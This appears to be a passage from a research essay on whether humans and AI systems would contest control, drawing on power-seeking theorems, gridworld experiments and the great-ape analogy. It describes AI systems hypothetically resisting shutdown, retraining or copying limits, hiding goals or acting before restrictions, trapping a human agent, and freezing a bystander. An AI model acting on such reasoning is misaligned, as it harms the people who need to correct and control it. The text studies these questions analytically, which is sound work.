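
By the theorem, if the players' payoffs always add up to a constant, c, then their POWER adds up to at least c. The total equals c exactly when their strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

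The proof uses the fact that the best payoff a player could get against the others' strategies is at least as high as the payoff it expects from its own strategy. The expected payoffs add up to c, so the best available payoffs add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already making its best response, whatever its goal turns out to be, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

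The game of matching pennies shows how the total can exceed the constant. Alice and Bob each show heads or tails at the same time. Alice gets 1 if the coins match, Bob gets 1 if they differ, and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always add up to 1. Each player has only one possible goal, so we don't need to average over goals.

| Alice's strategy | Bob's strategy | Alice's POWER | Bob's POWER | Total |
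|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Heads 70% of the time | Random | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| Always heads | Random | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If Alice and Bob both choose at random, neither could expect to win more than half the time by changing strategy. Their strategies are therefore a Nash equilibrium, and each player's POWER is 0.5, for a total of 1. If Alice always shows heads while Bob still chooses at random, he wins half the time but could win every time by showing tails, so his POWER is 1. Alice's is still 0.5, because no strategy can beat a random opponent more than half the time, and the total rises to 1.5.

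The extra 0.5 measures an opportunity that Bob has and is not using. The players are no better off, since exactly one of them still wins each round. If Alice stops being predictable, her own POWER stays the same, but Bob's falls from 1 to 0.5. When both always show heads, each could win every time if the other kept showing heads, so the total is 2 even though they can't both win. Stavrianos gives the example of a chess game between two beginners, in which either side could easily win by playing well.

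He takes the result to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter and take the opportunities open to them. This is a concern in a contest between humans and an AI system with completely opposed goals. As the AI system made fewer mistakes, humans would have fewer to exploit, so they could achieve less even if they made decisions as well as ever.

### Goals that are different but not opposed

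Stavrianos describes constant-sum games as cases of maximal misalignment, and the theorem covers only these games. Goals can differ without being opposed. Suppose a person wants to grow roses and an AI system wants to prove theorems, and each can fully succeed whatever the other does. If success is worth 1 to each, both have a POWER of 1, and neither could gain any by reducing the other's. The theorem therefore cannot show that power is scarce merely because humans and AI systems have different goals. There would have to be a further reason for scarcity, such as a shared resource or a rule that affects both. The section "If humans and AI systems need different things, what is left to fight over?" discusses experiments with unrelated goals in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards.

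Even if the total is constant, two players can both gain if a third loses. Demski points out that we can make any two-player game zero-sum by adding a third player whose payoff brings the total to zero, even if the original two have identical goals. In Read's interpretation, Machiavelli thought that the Senate and people of ancient Rome could both gain power, but only by conquering someone else. Similarly, two AI systems could both gain power while humanity loses it, or humans and one AI system could both gain power while another AI system loses it.

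Adding up POWER also requires a common scale for the players' payoffs. Demski multiplies Alice's payoffs in matching pennies by 100. She still has the same reasons to choose heads or tails, but the payoffs no longer have a constant sum. If both players choose at random, the total POWER becomes 50.5 instead of 1. Demski prefers to call such games completely adversarial, meaning that no outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. This definition does not depend on the units. There is no obvious common scale for human and AI payoffs, so it is safer to ask whether both sides could do better than how much power they have in total.

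Stavrianos conjectures that if all players have identical rewards, the opposite extreme from a constant-sum game, their total POWER equals the sum of the maximum POWER each could have. Partly aligned goals would then fall between the two extremes, perhaps according to how closely the players' rewards are correlated.

We can test the conjecture by changing Bob's goal so that he also gets 1 when the coins match. If both players always show heads, each has a POWER of 1, and the total of 2 is the highest possible. Bob can now benefit from Alice's predictability without making her worse off. But choosing at random is also a Nash equilibrium, and it gives each player a POWER of only 0.5, because neither can raise the chance of a match alone. Identical goals are therefore not enough, and the conjecture needs at least the further condition that the players coordinate well. Better coordination raises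 the total in this game, whereas better play reduces it towards the constant when the players have opposed goals.

Stavrianos and Turner later looked for a measure of alignment that would cover cases between complete conflict and complete agreement. One of their proposals defines misalignment as the sum of each player's best possible payoff minus the highest total the players could get in a single outcome. For the disconnection rule, the misalignment is 2 − 1 = 1 when payoffs are opposed, 2 − 1.6 = 0.4 when there is a good compromise, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both sides have the same favourite. They did not claim that this was the one correct measure, and they left its relationship to POWER for further work.

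The compromise case suggests that no single measure of misalignment will show who should worry about control. Misalignment in that case is less than half of what it is when payoffs are opposed, but humans still lose everything if the AI system decides alone. The measure reflects how much the two sides could gain from agreeing, not whether the side with the final say would agree to anything.

### Power over a partner who wants the same thing

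A party may have reason to limit another's power even when they share goals. *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Dennis, 2023) studies teams of AI agents that learn by trial and error to earn rewards. It measures one agent's power over another by how much the first could reduce the second's reward if it turned hostile for a single step. This is a form of power-over, whereas POWER measures what a player can achieve for itself.

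In one illustration, several agents turn raw material into a product. They can each work alone or form an assembly line, which is faster. But any agent on the line that fails or changes its behaviour stops production for everyone, so the faster arrangement also gives each agent more power over the others.

Li and Dennis quantify the trade-off in a small game. If both players cooperate, each gets 3. But if one cooperates and the other attacks, both get 0. A player can also defend itself, which guarantees it 2. Li and Dennis subtract a penalty of λ for each unit of power that the other player has. Cooperating is then worth 3 − 3λ and defending is worth 2, so a player should defend itself if λ is greater than 1/3.

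They also developed two training methods that include such a penalty. In a simulated kitchen where all agents had the same reward, teams trained with either method gave each member less power over the others than ordinarily trained teams did, and they avoided disaster when one agent stopped behaving as expected.

Neither player in the small game gains from attacking, so the only reason to defend is the chance of a fault, outside interference or a change in the other's goals. Humans could have the same reason for keeping the right to disconnect even an AI system that wanted exactly what they wanted. If this safeguard sometimes interrupted useful work, whether it was worth keeping would depend on how reliable they thought the system was.

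### Authority that lets others do more

Courts show that one party's control can increase what others can do. Suppose a lender has £100, and a borrower could turn it into £130. The borrower promises to repay £110. If nobody can enforce the promise and the borrower cares only about money, he will keep the £130. The lender expects this and does not lend, so the borrower gets nothing. If a court reliably orders repayment, the lender ends up with £110 and the borrower with £20.

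Neither the borrower nor the lender can overrule the court, so both have given up control over how any dispute ends. The borrower has also lost the option of keeping everything. Yet both are better off, and the borrower can now make a promise that a stranger will rely on. Parsons similarly argued that banks could not create credit if the law did not oblige borrowers to repay.

Human authority could benefit AI systems. An AI system that wanted to earn money by lawful trade, as Barnett suggests, would need its customers to pay their bills, and they would be much more likely to pay if a human court were willing to hear the system's claims. AI authority could also benefit humans. An AI system that settled small commercial disputes quickly and cheaply might make possible some deals that are now too risky because suing over a broken deal costs more than the deal is worth.

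For this to work, the judge must be willing to rule against itself or have no stake in the case. If the borrower were also the judge, he could cancel his own debt, and the lender would again have no assurance of repayment. An AI system with the final say over contracts could likewise cancel its own obligations. A human court that always sided with humans against AI systems would create the same problem.

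The losing side must also keep enough power to act later. Read draws on the political theorist Mark Haugaard, who argues that democratic elections increase the total power in a political system. The loser of an election accepts defeat because the rules preserve its ability to compete again, while in a lawless contest it might stay subordinate permanently. Read adds that the loser needs a real chance of winning next time, not just a formal right to stand. If AI systems became so much better at argument and campaigning that humans lost every dispute with them, humans would gain little from rules that treated both sides alike.

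Read considers it very unlikely that both sides will gain power from a highly unequal relationship. He also distinguishes having power from receiving benefits. A slaveholder who feeds his slaves well does not make them powerful, because what they receive depends entirely on him. Humans living comfortably under AI systems that had the final say would be in a similar position, because they could do nothing to protect that comfort if the systems' goals changed.

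Others can correct a court but not such a ruler, so lenders do not have to rely on any one judge's goodwill. Nobody could correct a party that had the final say over who decides every question. It might still enforce contracts fairly, and people might prosper as a result, but they would have to trust its goals in a way that lenders do not have to trust a court's. The section "Could humans and AI systems share authority by agreement?" covers whether humans and AI systems could avoid this by dividing authority.

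## If humans and AI systems need different things, what is left to fight over?

If control is only a means to other ends, the final say on a question is worth no more than the outcome it secures, so parties that care about separate outcomes have no reason to fight over it. Humans and AI systems could each make all the decisions that matter to them, and neither would want the other's share. This is the strongest objection to Premise 3. Someone who raises it accepts that control helps with almost any goal, but argues that control over a particular decision helps only if that decision affects the goal.

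We can make this exact. The final say on a question is worth, to each party, its payoff under the rule it would choose minus its payoff under the rule the other party would choose:

worth of the final say = payoff under own rule − payoff under the other's rule

The difference is zero for a party that doesn't care which rule applies, and zero for both parties if they would choose the same rule. A question is contested only if the difference is above zero for both. We calculate each party's difference from its own payoffs alone, so we don't need a common scale for humans and AI systems, which we did need when adding up their POWER.

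The payoffs in the table are invented. We suppose that a party that does not care about a question would toss a coin between two options. If the AI system set the fishing quotas, for example, humans would have an even chance of getting a rule worth 10 to them or one worth 2, for an average of 6.

| Question | Humans' payoffs (own rule, AI system's rule) | AI system's payoffs (own rule, humans' rule) | Worth to humans | Worth to AI system |
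|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many fish may boats catch? | 10, 6 | 5, 5 | 4 | 0 |
| How should a data centre arrange its machines? | 5, 5 | 8, 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Who may switch off, copy or retrain the AI system? | 9, 1 | 9, 3 | 8 | 6 |

The objection holds for the fish and the machines. People want to set the fishing quotas themselves because a careless choice could empty the sea, but the AI system would gain nothing by setting them. The AI system wants to arrange the machines, and people have no reason to stop it. The two sides are in conflict only over who decides about switching off, copying and retraining, because humans lose 8 if the AI system decides and the AI system loses 6 if humans do.

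One such question is enough to make both sides care about who decides in general. If a single body will settle all three questions and the payoffs add up, control of that body is worth 12 to humans and 8 to the AI system, although they disagree about only one thing. If they could first agree that humans set the quotas and the AI system arranges the machines, the stakes would fall to 8 for humans and 6 for the AI system. The section "Could humans and AI systems share authority by agreement?" covers whether such a bargain would hold.

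A decision that seems to concern only one party can also affect the other. The arrangement of the machines matters to humans if it determines whether an engineer can reach the main switch. Fishing quotas matter to the AI system if trawlers keep cutting the undersea cable that connects it to its customers. Different material needs probably make such overlaps rarer, but they don't rule them out, because decisions can affect much more than what either party consumes.

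Some people want control for its own sake, contrary to another assumption behind the objection. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed an experimental method for separating the value of a decision right in itself from its value as a means. A large majority of their subjects valued the right to decide beyond what it gained them. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux, who describe the subjects as Swiss, say this extra value was large enough to matter economically. Bartling and colleagues suggest that it may help to explain why managers value power and why organisations struggle to reassign decision rights.

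Suppose people put an extra value of 1 on making any decision themselves. The arrangement of the machines is then worth 1 to humans and 2 to the AI system, so it becomes contested too. The quotas stay uncontested unless the AI system also values deciding for its own sake. Economists make a similar distinction when they study elections. Bernhardt, Duggan and Squintani mention models in which candidates care about policy and others in which they care about holding office. A candidate who cared only about policy would have no reason to oppose a rival with the same platform, but one who wanted the office would still run. The objection works only if AI systems care only about policy, and even then we would need to find out which policies both sides care about.

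### Decisions that could matter to both sides

The most likely remaining source of conflict is the rules for shutting down and modifying AI systems. An AI system can usually do more to achieve its goal if it keeps running and the goal stays the same, but people correct a faulty system by switching it off or retraining it.

How much an AI system could lose from shutdown depends on how long its work takes. Suppose officials disconnect a data centre at random times, once every thousand hours on average. Bales's one-minute trading adviser has about a one in 60,000 chance of losing power before it finishes. A system with a year-long project has a more than 99.9 per cent chance of losing power at least once, though it may lose only a little time if the officials soon reconnect it and it can resume from saved work.

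The system also loses little from being shut down if something else would finish the job. An AI system whose goal is to get a bridge built does not have to build it itself, so it might accept shutdown as long as a copy was running elsewhere. That makes the rule on copying more important to its goal. The rule also matters to people, because a system with a thousand copies is much harder to switch off than a system with one.

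Retraining can be worse than shutdown from the system's point of view. If engineers switch off the bridge-builder, it stops helping with the bridge, but if they give it a new goal, it may use the same skills to have the bridge demolished. It would not object to retraining that made it a better engineer and left its goal unchanged. None of these rules matter to a system if it can achieve its goal almost at once, if people would pursue the goal just as well without it, or if the goal includes leaving such decisions to people.

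A second source of conflict is the human ability to build rival systems. In Bardi's forecast, most AI systems end up in space, where they take nothing that humans need. People on the ground could still design a new system that outcompeted or disabled the ones in orbit. An AI system would care about a new rival if its goal was competitive, such as earning more than any other trading system, or if it wanted the whole world to turn out a particular way over a long period. It would not care if it only wanted someone to prove a theorem, because a second prover would make success more likely. People would want to keep the right to build new systems even if the old ones objected, both to get better service and to have some defence if an old system went wrong.

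Grace argues that we should compare AI agents with people who have the best current tools, including AI tools that have no goals of their own. An agent that makes art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one using the image generators of late 2022. If people keep getting such tools, the gap stays small and an AI agent gains power more slowly. An agent with long-term ambitions therefore has a reason to want a say over which tools people may build, and people have a reason to keep that say.

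Even if an AI system doesn't need the land and energy that humans need, it could still want them if its goal has no upper limit. A system that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible may need only one small data centre to keep running, but every additional solar farm would let it calculate more digits, so it has a reason to want any land where a panel would work. A system that wants only the first trillion digits has no such reason once it has them. The bliss point that Smith imagines would also remove the reason to keep acquiring land.

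Thorstad's paper quotes Turner and colleagues' conjecture that agents valuing the distant future almost as much as the present would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. Thorstad replies that their theorems do not support this without further argument. The theorems concern agents that put themselves in a better position to achieve their goals, and an agent could do that in order to save the whales. We cannot tell whether an agent would take anything from us until we know what it is trying to achieve. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which treats AI as far more dangerous than Thorstad does, also predicts that some goals will encourage power-seeking more than others, and that the most trouble will come from ambitious, open-ended goals that a system pursues under little supervision.

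The boundary that Bardi leaves undecided could cause conflict even if both sides have limited goals. The right to move it may matter little to either side for centuries and then matter a great deal, for instance if a river shifts or a population grows. An AI system would care about that right in advance only if its goal extended that far into the future.

Property rules matter to an AI system that holds assets and expects to use them later. A system with a ten-year plan to save for a telescope would lose everything if a parliament confiscated its savings in the ninth year, while a system that does one job with equipment its owner supplies would lose nothing. Grace thinks that AI systems may well belong to humans and receive no wages, since they would not need pay as motivation. The owners would collect the proceeds, and a dispute over taxing those proceeds would be an ordinary dispute among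 people. She adds that AI systems without the legal rights of humans might be at a disadvantage in trade and politics. By the formula, that gives an AI system with long-term plans a reason to want those rights changed, and it gives people who fear such plans a reason to refuse.

Property is also where the two sides have most in common. Both would usually prefer stable rules to none, and they may disagree only about exceptions, such as whether a court can cancel a contract that an AI system negotiated with someone who did not understand it. Both sides would still value having the final say on those exceptions, but far less than they value having property rules at all.

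### Small stakes and half-hearted agents

Control over laws and decisions can have some value to each side, but very little. Thorstad gives the example of a system that slightly overvalues humans drinking green tea. Because its goals differ from ours, it would choose a different rule on some questions, perhaps about tariffs on tea. Neither side would lose much if the other decided those questions.

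Thorstad describes two much larger departures that could lead to catastrophe. In catastrophic underweighting, an AI system gives far too little weight to some kinds of human disempowerment. In rapid swamping, it values some other goal so much that an achievable amount of success outweighs its objection to disempowering humans, however strong. In either case, the final say on shutdown would matter a great deal to the system, because people would certainly try to stop it. Thorstad doubts that training would go wrong badly enough to produce either.

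The formula also assumes that a party acts on what control is worth to it. Grace doubts that useful AI systems must do this. She describes "weak pseudo-agents", which make some result more likely without taking every opportunity to bring it about. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of fixed reflexes, such as moving north when it is in the hallway, and might keep a house tidy for years. Control over the household budget would have some value to the robot under the formula, because it could buy better brooms, but the robot would never try to gain that control because it has no reflex for doing so.

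Grace expects companies to have reasons to build such systems. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. If full-blown maximisers tend to do damage whenever their goals are slightly wrong, their users will be among the first to suffer. But a company that wants strategies it would not have thought of itself will have to give its AI system more freedom than the robot has. How strong the commercial pressure is in each direction is an empirical question that Grace does not claim to have settled.

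### Harris and Suo's gridworlds

Nobody can yet observe humans and very powerful AI systems with unrelated goals, but Harris and Suo, at Gladstone AI, simulated a very simple version of this situation in *Instrumental convergence* (2022), a three-part series on the AI Alignment Forum. They extended the definition of POWER from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) to two agents.

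Their agents move around a small grid. One of them, Agent H, stands for a human. The other, Agent A, stands for a powerful AI system that learns much faster than humans do. The simulation has three stages:

1. Agent H learns the best way to behave for each of many randomly drawn goals, while Agent A moves about at random like a part of nature.
2. Harris and Suo freeze what Agent H has learned. Agent A then learns the best way to behave for each of its own goals, given how Agent H behaves.
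3. They calculate each agent's POWER in every possible starting state, averaging over all the pairs of goals.

The first grid was three cells by three. Each agent could be in any of the nine cells, and the two could share one, so there were 81 joint states. When the agents always had identical goals, the two had equal POWER in each state. Agent H had slightly more POWER when Agent A was in the centre and Agent H was in a corner (0.921) than when their positions were swapped (0.914), because Agent A was more capable and had the same goals.

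When the goals were statistically unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWER across the 81 states was about −0.5, so states that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. Agent H did best when it was in the centre, with many moves open, and Agent A was stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo call this pattern instrumental misalignment by default. The constant-sum theorem does not explain it, since unrelated rewards do not add up to a fixed total.

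They then mixed the two cases by giving the agents identical goals in some draws and unrelated goals in the rest. The correlation between the agents' POWER reached zero when the correlation between their goals was about 0.2, which in this set-up means their goals were identical in about one draw in five. So a modest amount of agreement removed the average conflict, though the figure depends on this way of mixing goals.

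The third part of the series moved the agents to a maze with 31 open cells. Harris and Suo compared short-sighted agents (discount rate γ = 0.1) with far-sighted ones (γ = 0.99). They also added a no-overlap rule, which stopped the agents from sharing a cell and so let them block each other. The table gives the correlation between the agents' POWER when their goals were unrelated.

| Agents | Agents can share a cell | No-overlap rule |
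|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Short-sighted agents were less opposed under a rule that let them block each other's way. In two states, Agent H stood in the same place, while Agent A was either right beside it in a corridor or further off at a junction. Without the rule, Agent H had more POWER when Agent A was in the corridor (0.680 against 0.653), because Agent A had fewer moves there. With the rule, Agent H had less POWER when Agent A was in the corridor (0.640 against 0.651), because Agent A blocked its path. Agent A also lost POWER from being too close, so the two had a common interest in keeping apart.

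For far-sighted agents, the rule made things worse. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right corner, and Agent A had its highest POWER in exactly the states where Agent H was inside the corridor and Agent A could reach the exit in time to shut it in. Agent H's POWER was very low in those states. Agent A had no such advantage when it looked only a few moves ahead. Harris and Suo noticed that the advantage appeared rather suddenly as they raised γ above about 0.9, although they did not publish the data.

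### A stake in every state

Harris described the results as "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", at least in the settings they tried. Whether the results are also evidence about parties with separate needs depends on how the simulation assigns rewards. Harris and Suo drew each agent's reward separately for every joint state, meaning every combination of the two agents' positions. If Agent A moves one cell, Agent H faces a completely new set of rewards, even if H has not moved and nothing blocks its way.

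The agents' goals are therefore unrelated only in the sense that we can't infer what Agent A wants from what Agent H wants. Both always want something about the same facts, including where the other agent is. Every state is like the question in the earlier table of who may switch off the AI system, which matters to both sides, rather than the fishing quotas, which matter to only one.

The correlation of −0.5 on the small grid comes entirely from the agents' shared stake. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell, and the agents could share cells, each agent's POWER would depend only on its own position. Each position of one agent occurs once with each position of the other among the 81 states, so the correlation between their POWER would be exactly zero.

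The no-overlap rule is more relevant to separate needs, because blocking a corridor would harm Agent H even if it cared only about its own position. But Harris and Suo did not test a version in which each agent cares only about its own position, so we do not know how strong the effect would be. Agent A might also have less reason to trap Agent H in that version. With joint rewards, the trap stops Agent H from disturbing an arrangement that Agent A likes. If Agent A cared only about its own cell, it would gain from the trap only if Agent H might otherwise get in its way.

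The results are also lopsided. Wherever the agents could pass through each other, Agent A's POWER hardly depended on where Agent H was, probably because Agent A had learned to exploit Agent H's fixed habits. The negative correlation arose mainly because Agent H did worse when Agent A had more freedom. The human therefore has a reason to restrict the AI system, and the AI system has a reason to resist, but the AI system has very little reason to restrict the human except in the corridor.

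Agent H's habits are fixed by design. It learned them before Agent A was capable, and it can't adapt, bargain or build a gate across the corridor. Harris and Suo defend this as a simplified picture of a world where AI systems learn far faster than people, but accept that it suits the long run better than the period when humans and AI systems are closer to equals. They describe their findings as existence proofs based on a few examples and call for a more systematic study. They say several things might change the results, including how Agent A behaves while Agent H is learning, and rewards that are mostly zero with a few very large ones, as real rewards often are.

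### One goal each

Harris and Suo released their code so that others could reproduce the figures, but there seems to be no published independent replication. In a later experiment, reported in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing separate goals, although their question was what happens to a bystander when an AI assistant helps somebody else.

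The simulations take place on five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each have a goal cell. Whoever reaches their goal gets one point, and a new goal appears elsewhere. Neither gains or loses points because of where the other is standing. The assistant works only for the user and does not know what the bystander wants.

Yang and colleagues measure an agent's control by its empowerment, meaning how much information its actions carry about the state that follows. If an agent picks at random among four moves and each leads to a different place, its empowerment over one step is two bits. If a box or another agent blocks every move, the first agent's empowerment is zero. The experiments measure empowerment over three steps. They count the bystander as disempowered if it has less empowerment with the trained assistant than with an assistant that acts at random.

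One kind of assistant was trained to maximise the user's empowerment, and the other to work out the user's current goal and pursue it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment, based on 100 random layouts per row.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant pursues the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
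| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The figures near 50 per cent are weak evidence because the paper counts any loss of empowerment, however small. Even an assistant that made no real difference to the bystander would appear slightly worse than the random one in about half of the layouts, because the measurements are noisy. The figures of 27 and 96 per cent are more informative, since the grids and the assistant's abilities were the same and only its objective differed.

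Yang and colleagues think the goal-pursuing assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. When the bystander came near the user, the assistant repeatedly froze it for three steps at a time. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment expected a bystander to move at random, so it had less to gain from stopping one.

In other layouts, the bystander lost control without any such interference. One assistant that could push boxes but not pull them ended up on the bystander's goal and stayed there for the rest of the run. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box. The assistant could have moved the box at any time but left it there because the user's goal never appeared in that corner.

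This experiment is better evidence than the earlier gridworlds that parties with their own goals can come into conflict. But the conflict comes from sharing a space, and the grids are so small that the parties can hardly avoid each other. The bystander also follows a fixed plan and never learns to respond. The experiment doesn't include an AI system with needs of its own, since the assistant's only aim is to help the user.

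Yang and colleagues also tried training an assistant on the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment, with equal weight on each. This assistant increased the bystander's empowerment in about half of the layouts where an ordinary assistant had reduced it, and had no significant effect in the rest. The user earned significantly fewer points. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that there is no correct answer to who should come first. Somebody has to choose the weights, and the user and the bystander would choose differently.

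A ban on freezing would divide them in the same way, but how hard the user's side would resist it depends on the assistant. By the formula, the final say on the ban is worth a good deal to the bystander whenever the assistant is inclined to freeze the bystander. An assistant that pursues the user's inferred goal freezes constantly, so it would lose more from the ban than one that maximises the user's empowerment, which seldom needs to freeze. The user's and the bystander's needs are the same in both cases.

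## Does the comparison with great apes leave out the contest over authority?

People who warn about AI often compare humanity's future to the present situation of the great apes. Humans outsmarted the apes, which now survive in shrinking forests, and a machine cleverer than humans might leave humans in a similar position. One could object that this comparison is only about food and habitat. On that reading, an AI system that needs neither would have no reason to push humans aside, and the comparison would leave out the contest over who has final authority over laws and decisions.

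The objection does not apply to Stuart Russell, who coined the term "gorilla problem" in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. Russell writes that the ancestors of modern gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human line about ten million years ago, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what humans allow them. In a passage that the Cato Institute quotes in its review of the book, he describes the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy" alongside much more intelligent machines. The humans in Bales's example, who keep the Earth while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy, have lost their supremacy, meaning final authority over others, but kept much of their autonomy, meaning control over their own affairs.

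Russell's account of the danger is also about control, since he expects a very intelligent machine to stop people from switching it off. He proposes building machines that are unsure what people want, which would give them a reason to defer to people and let themselves be switched off. He was still using the comparison with great apes in a 2025 podcast interview, The Diary Of CEO's *The Man Who Wrote The Book On AI*.

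In *Domination*, Butterick moves Russell's point further away from food and habitat. He says he fears an entity that could turn people into domesticated animals grazing in its pasture, not superior intelligence as such, which he meets all the time in his work. He thinks AI could wreck a political system without killing anyone.

The objection fits Bardi much better, since he argues that chimpanzees and bonobos survived because they never competed directly with humans. It also fits part of Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, which offers the hope that humans will keep an ecological niche because machines do not need oxygen or organic food. Each argument leaves open who would make the rules inside the niche.

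### What happened to the apes

The conservation figures count against Bardi's explanation. The table's gorilla figures come from an assessment by the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), reported in Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026). Indonesia's forestry ministry surveyed the two orangutan species on Sumatra between 2021 and 2023, according to The Jakarta Post's *Sumatran, Tapanuli orangutan populations down nearly 20%, Forestry Ministry says* (2026). The Borneo figures come from a Korean news article, Jeong's *멸종 위기 '오랑우탄'…다음은 우리일 수 있다* (2026). State of the Apes' *Apes Overview* gives an older figure for bonobos, which is a minimum because researchers had surveyed only 30 per cent of the species' historic range.

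| Ape | Estimated number in the wild | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain gorilla | More than 1,000 | Up from fewer than 620 in the 1980s |
| Grauer's gorilla | Fewer than 7,000 | Down about 60% in some 20 years |
| Sumatran orangutan | 11,694 | Down 19.5% since 2011, counted together with the Tapanuli orangutan |
| Tapanuli orangutan | 716 | As above |
| Bornean orangutan | About 104,700 | Fell by more than 100,000 between 1999 and 2015 |
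| Bonobo | At least 15,000–20,000 | Decreasing |

In *The APES Atlas*, Ordaz-Nemeth and Mizero Bazina (2026) summarise the threats that experts reported at 70 gorilla sites between 2015 and 2025. Hunting was the most widespread, followed by logging, agriculture and mining, and disease was a significant threat at many sites. The threats also reinforce one another, as when a new road destroys some forest and lets hunters reach the rest.

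Small-scale farming and logging account for around 70 per cent of direct forest loss in the Tapanuli orangutan's range on Sumatra, according to Mongabay's *Orangutan Day* (2026). A hydropower plant and a gold mine are also causing forest loss. In November 2025, a cyclone set off landslides that killed an estimated 58 Tapanuli orangutans, about 7 per cent of the species. Indonesia's deputy forestry minister named these disasters among the causes of the orangutans' decline, but they happened about two years after the survey ended, so they cannot have caused any of the 19.5 per cent decline.

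Most of this harm is a side effect of people pursuing other things they want, such as timber and farmland. Hunters do kill apes on purpose, but they do it for meat or to capture an infant to sell as a pet. People don't kill apes to stop them from making decisions.

Apes do compete with humans for land, and they mostly lose. Mountain gorillas are the only growing population in the table, and they live closest to people. They occupy small areas surrounded by dense human settlement, which exposes them to disease and disturbance. They have recovered because people patrol their forests, treat their injuries and check on them daily. This is much closer to Russell's picture than to Bardi's, because the gorillas' future depends on human decisions.

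Killing or capturing great apes is now illegal in every country where they live, according to a report prepared for CITES, the treaty on international trade in endangered species. *GRASP & IUCN Great Apes Status Report 2018* describes enforcement as a major challenge in many countries, and armed groups control much of the mining in the range of Grauer's gorilla. In the terms used earlier, governments have formal authority over the apes, whoever holds the forest often has effective control, and the apes have neither.

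The comparison does leave out the contest over authority, because great apes never had any authority over humans. A male gorilla may decide where his group sleeps, but no gorilla ever made a rule that a human had to obey. Humans could therefore take the forest without first taking lawmaking power away from gorillas. The comparison can illustrate what it is like to live under another party's final say, but it can't explain how a party that has the final say loses it.

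### What humans have that the apes did not

Legislatures, courts, police forces and electricity companies already answer to people, at least formally. This makes a contest over authority more likely with AI systems than it was between early humans and great apes, because an AI system whose plans break the law has a reason to get the law changed, whereas early humans wanted nothing that a gorilla could have granted or refused. But it also gives humans an advantage, because they can decide what an AI system may own, who may run it and when to cut its power, and the system has to overcome those decisions to carry out any plans they block.

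Humans can also see the contest coming. A commentary in the Taipei Times (2024) emphasises that the apes' ancestors gave rise to humans by pure chance, while people are developing AI knowingly. Foresight lets people test a system before they rely on it, or decide not to build it, but it may also start a conflict sooner. Gorillas never gave humans a reason to strike first, but people who expect to lose control may restrict AI systems early, which gives a system with different goals a reason to hide those goals or to act before the restrictions take effect.

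Humans' greatest advantage over the apes may be that they build the AI systems they would contend with. The apes' ancestors had no influence over what humans would value, but engineers can try to train an AI system to leave certain decisions to people, and replace it if the training fails. How much this helps depends on whether the training works and whether people build AI systems carefully even when a competitor does not. Scientific American describes a scenario with two countries run by AI, one devoted to looking after its human population and the other to acquiring resources and better technology. The second grows stronger and may take over the first. Even if most developers train their systems to defer to people, a few who don't could decide the outcome.

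Finally, people are placing AI systems inside the institutions themselves, which the section "Is control over decisions already moving to AI systems?" covers. The great ape comparison has no equivalent, because humans did not gain power over gorillas by working for them. An AI system that already runs the regulator's computers has less reason to fight for control, since it may acquire it by doing its job. That makes an open struggle less likely, but it also weakens the advantage humans have from already being in office, and there may be no obvious moment when people would think to resist.

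### A leap that happens once

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding argues that the gap between AI and humans cannot be like the gap between humans and chimpanzees, because the main differences between the two species are steps from zero to one. Chimpanzees lack the symbolic language that lets humans build up a science of physics, and although they use sticks and stones, they don't improve on their ancestors' tools as humans do. An AI system could extend human science and technology, perhaps a great deal, but it could not repeat the step from having none to having some.

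Vinding adds that individual brains explain less of human power than people assume. Early humans probably had roughly the same capacity for science as people today but lacked a culture that could teach it to them. If so, a cleverer machine would not automatically gain the kind of power over humans that humans have over chimpanzees. He disputes the idea that AI will be as incomprehensible to us as politics is to a chimpanzee, and the expectation that a single system will suddenly get far ahead of everyone else. He stresses that this does not justify complacency about AI.

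Vinding is probably right that people could understand a good deal about a much more capable AI system. They could work out its energy use from physics and some of its incentives from economics, whereas chimpanzees can do neither for us. But understanding a rival is not enough to overrule it, as Vinding's own chess example shows. A beginner has a rating of about 300, the best human rating ever is 2882, and estimates put perfect play at around 3600. Vinding points out that the best human is much closer to perfection than to a beginner. Yet by the standard rating formula, the best human would score only about 1.6 points in 100 games against a perfect player, despite knowing the rules and following most of the moves.

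Another criticism is that humans and chimpanzees are only one case. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, finds no general rule that the more intelligent animal wins. Chimpanzees do not control the forests they share with leopards, which are less intelligent but sometimes kill them. Human dominance may therefore depend on a threshold that only humans have crossed, and nobody knows whether there is another above it.

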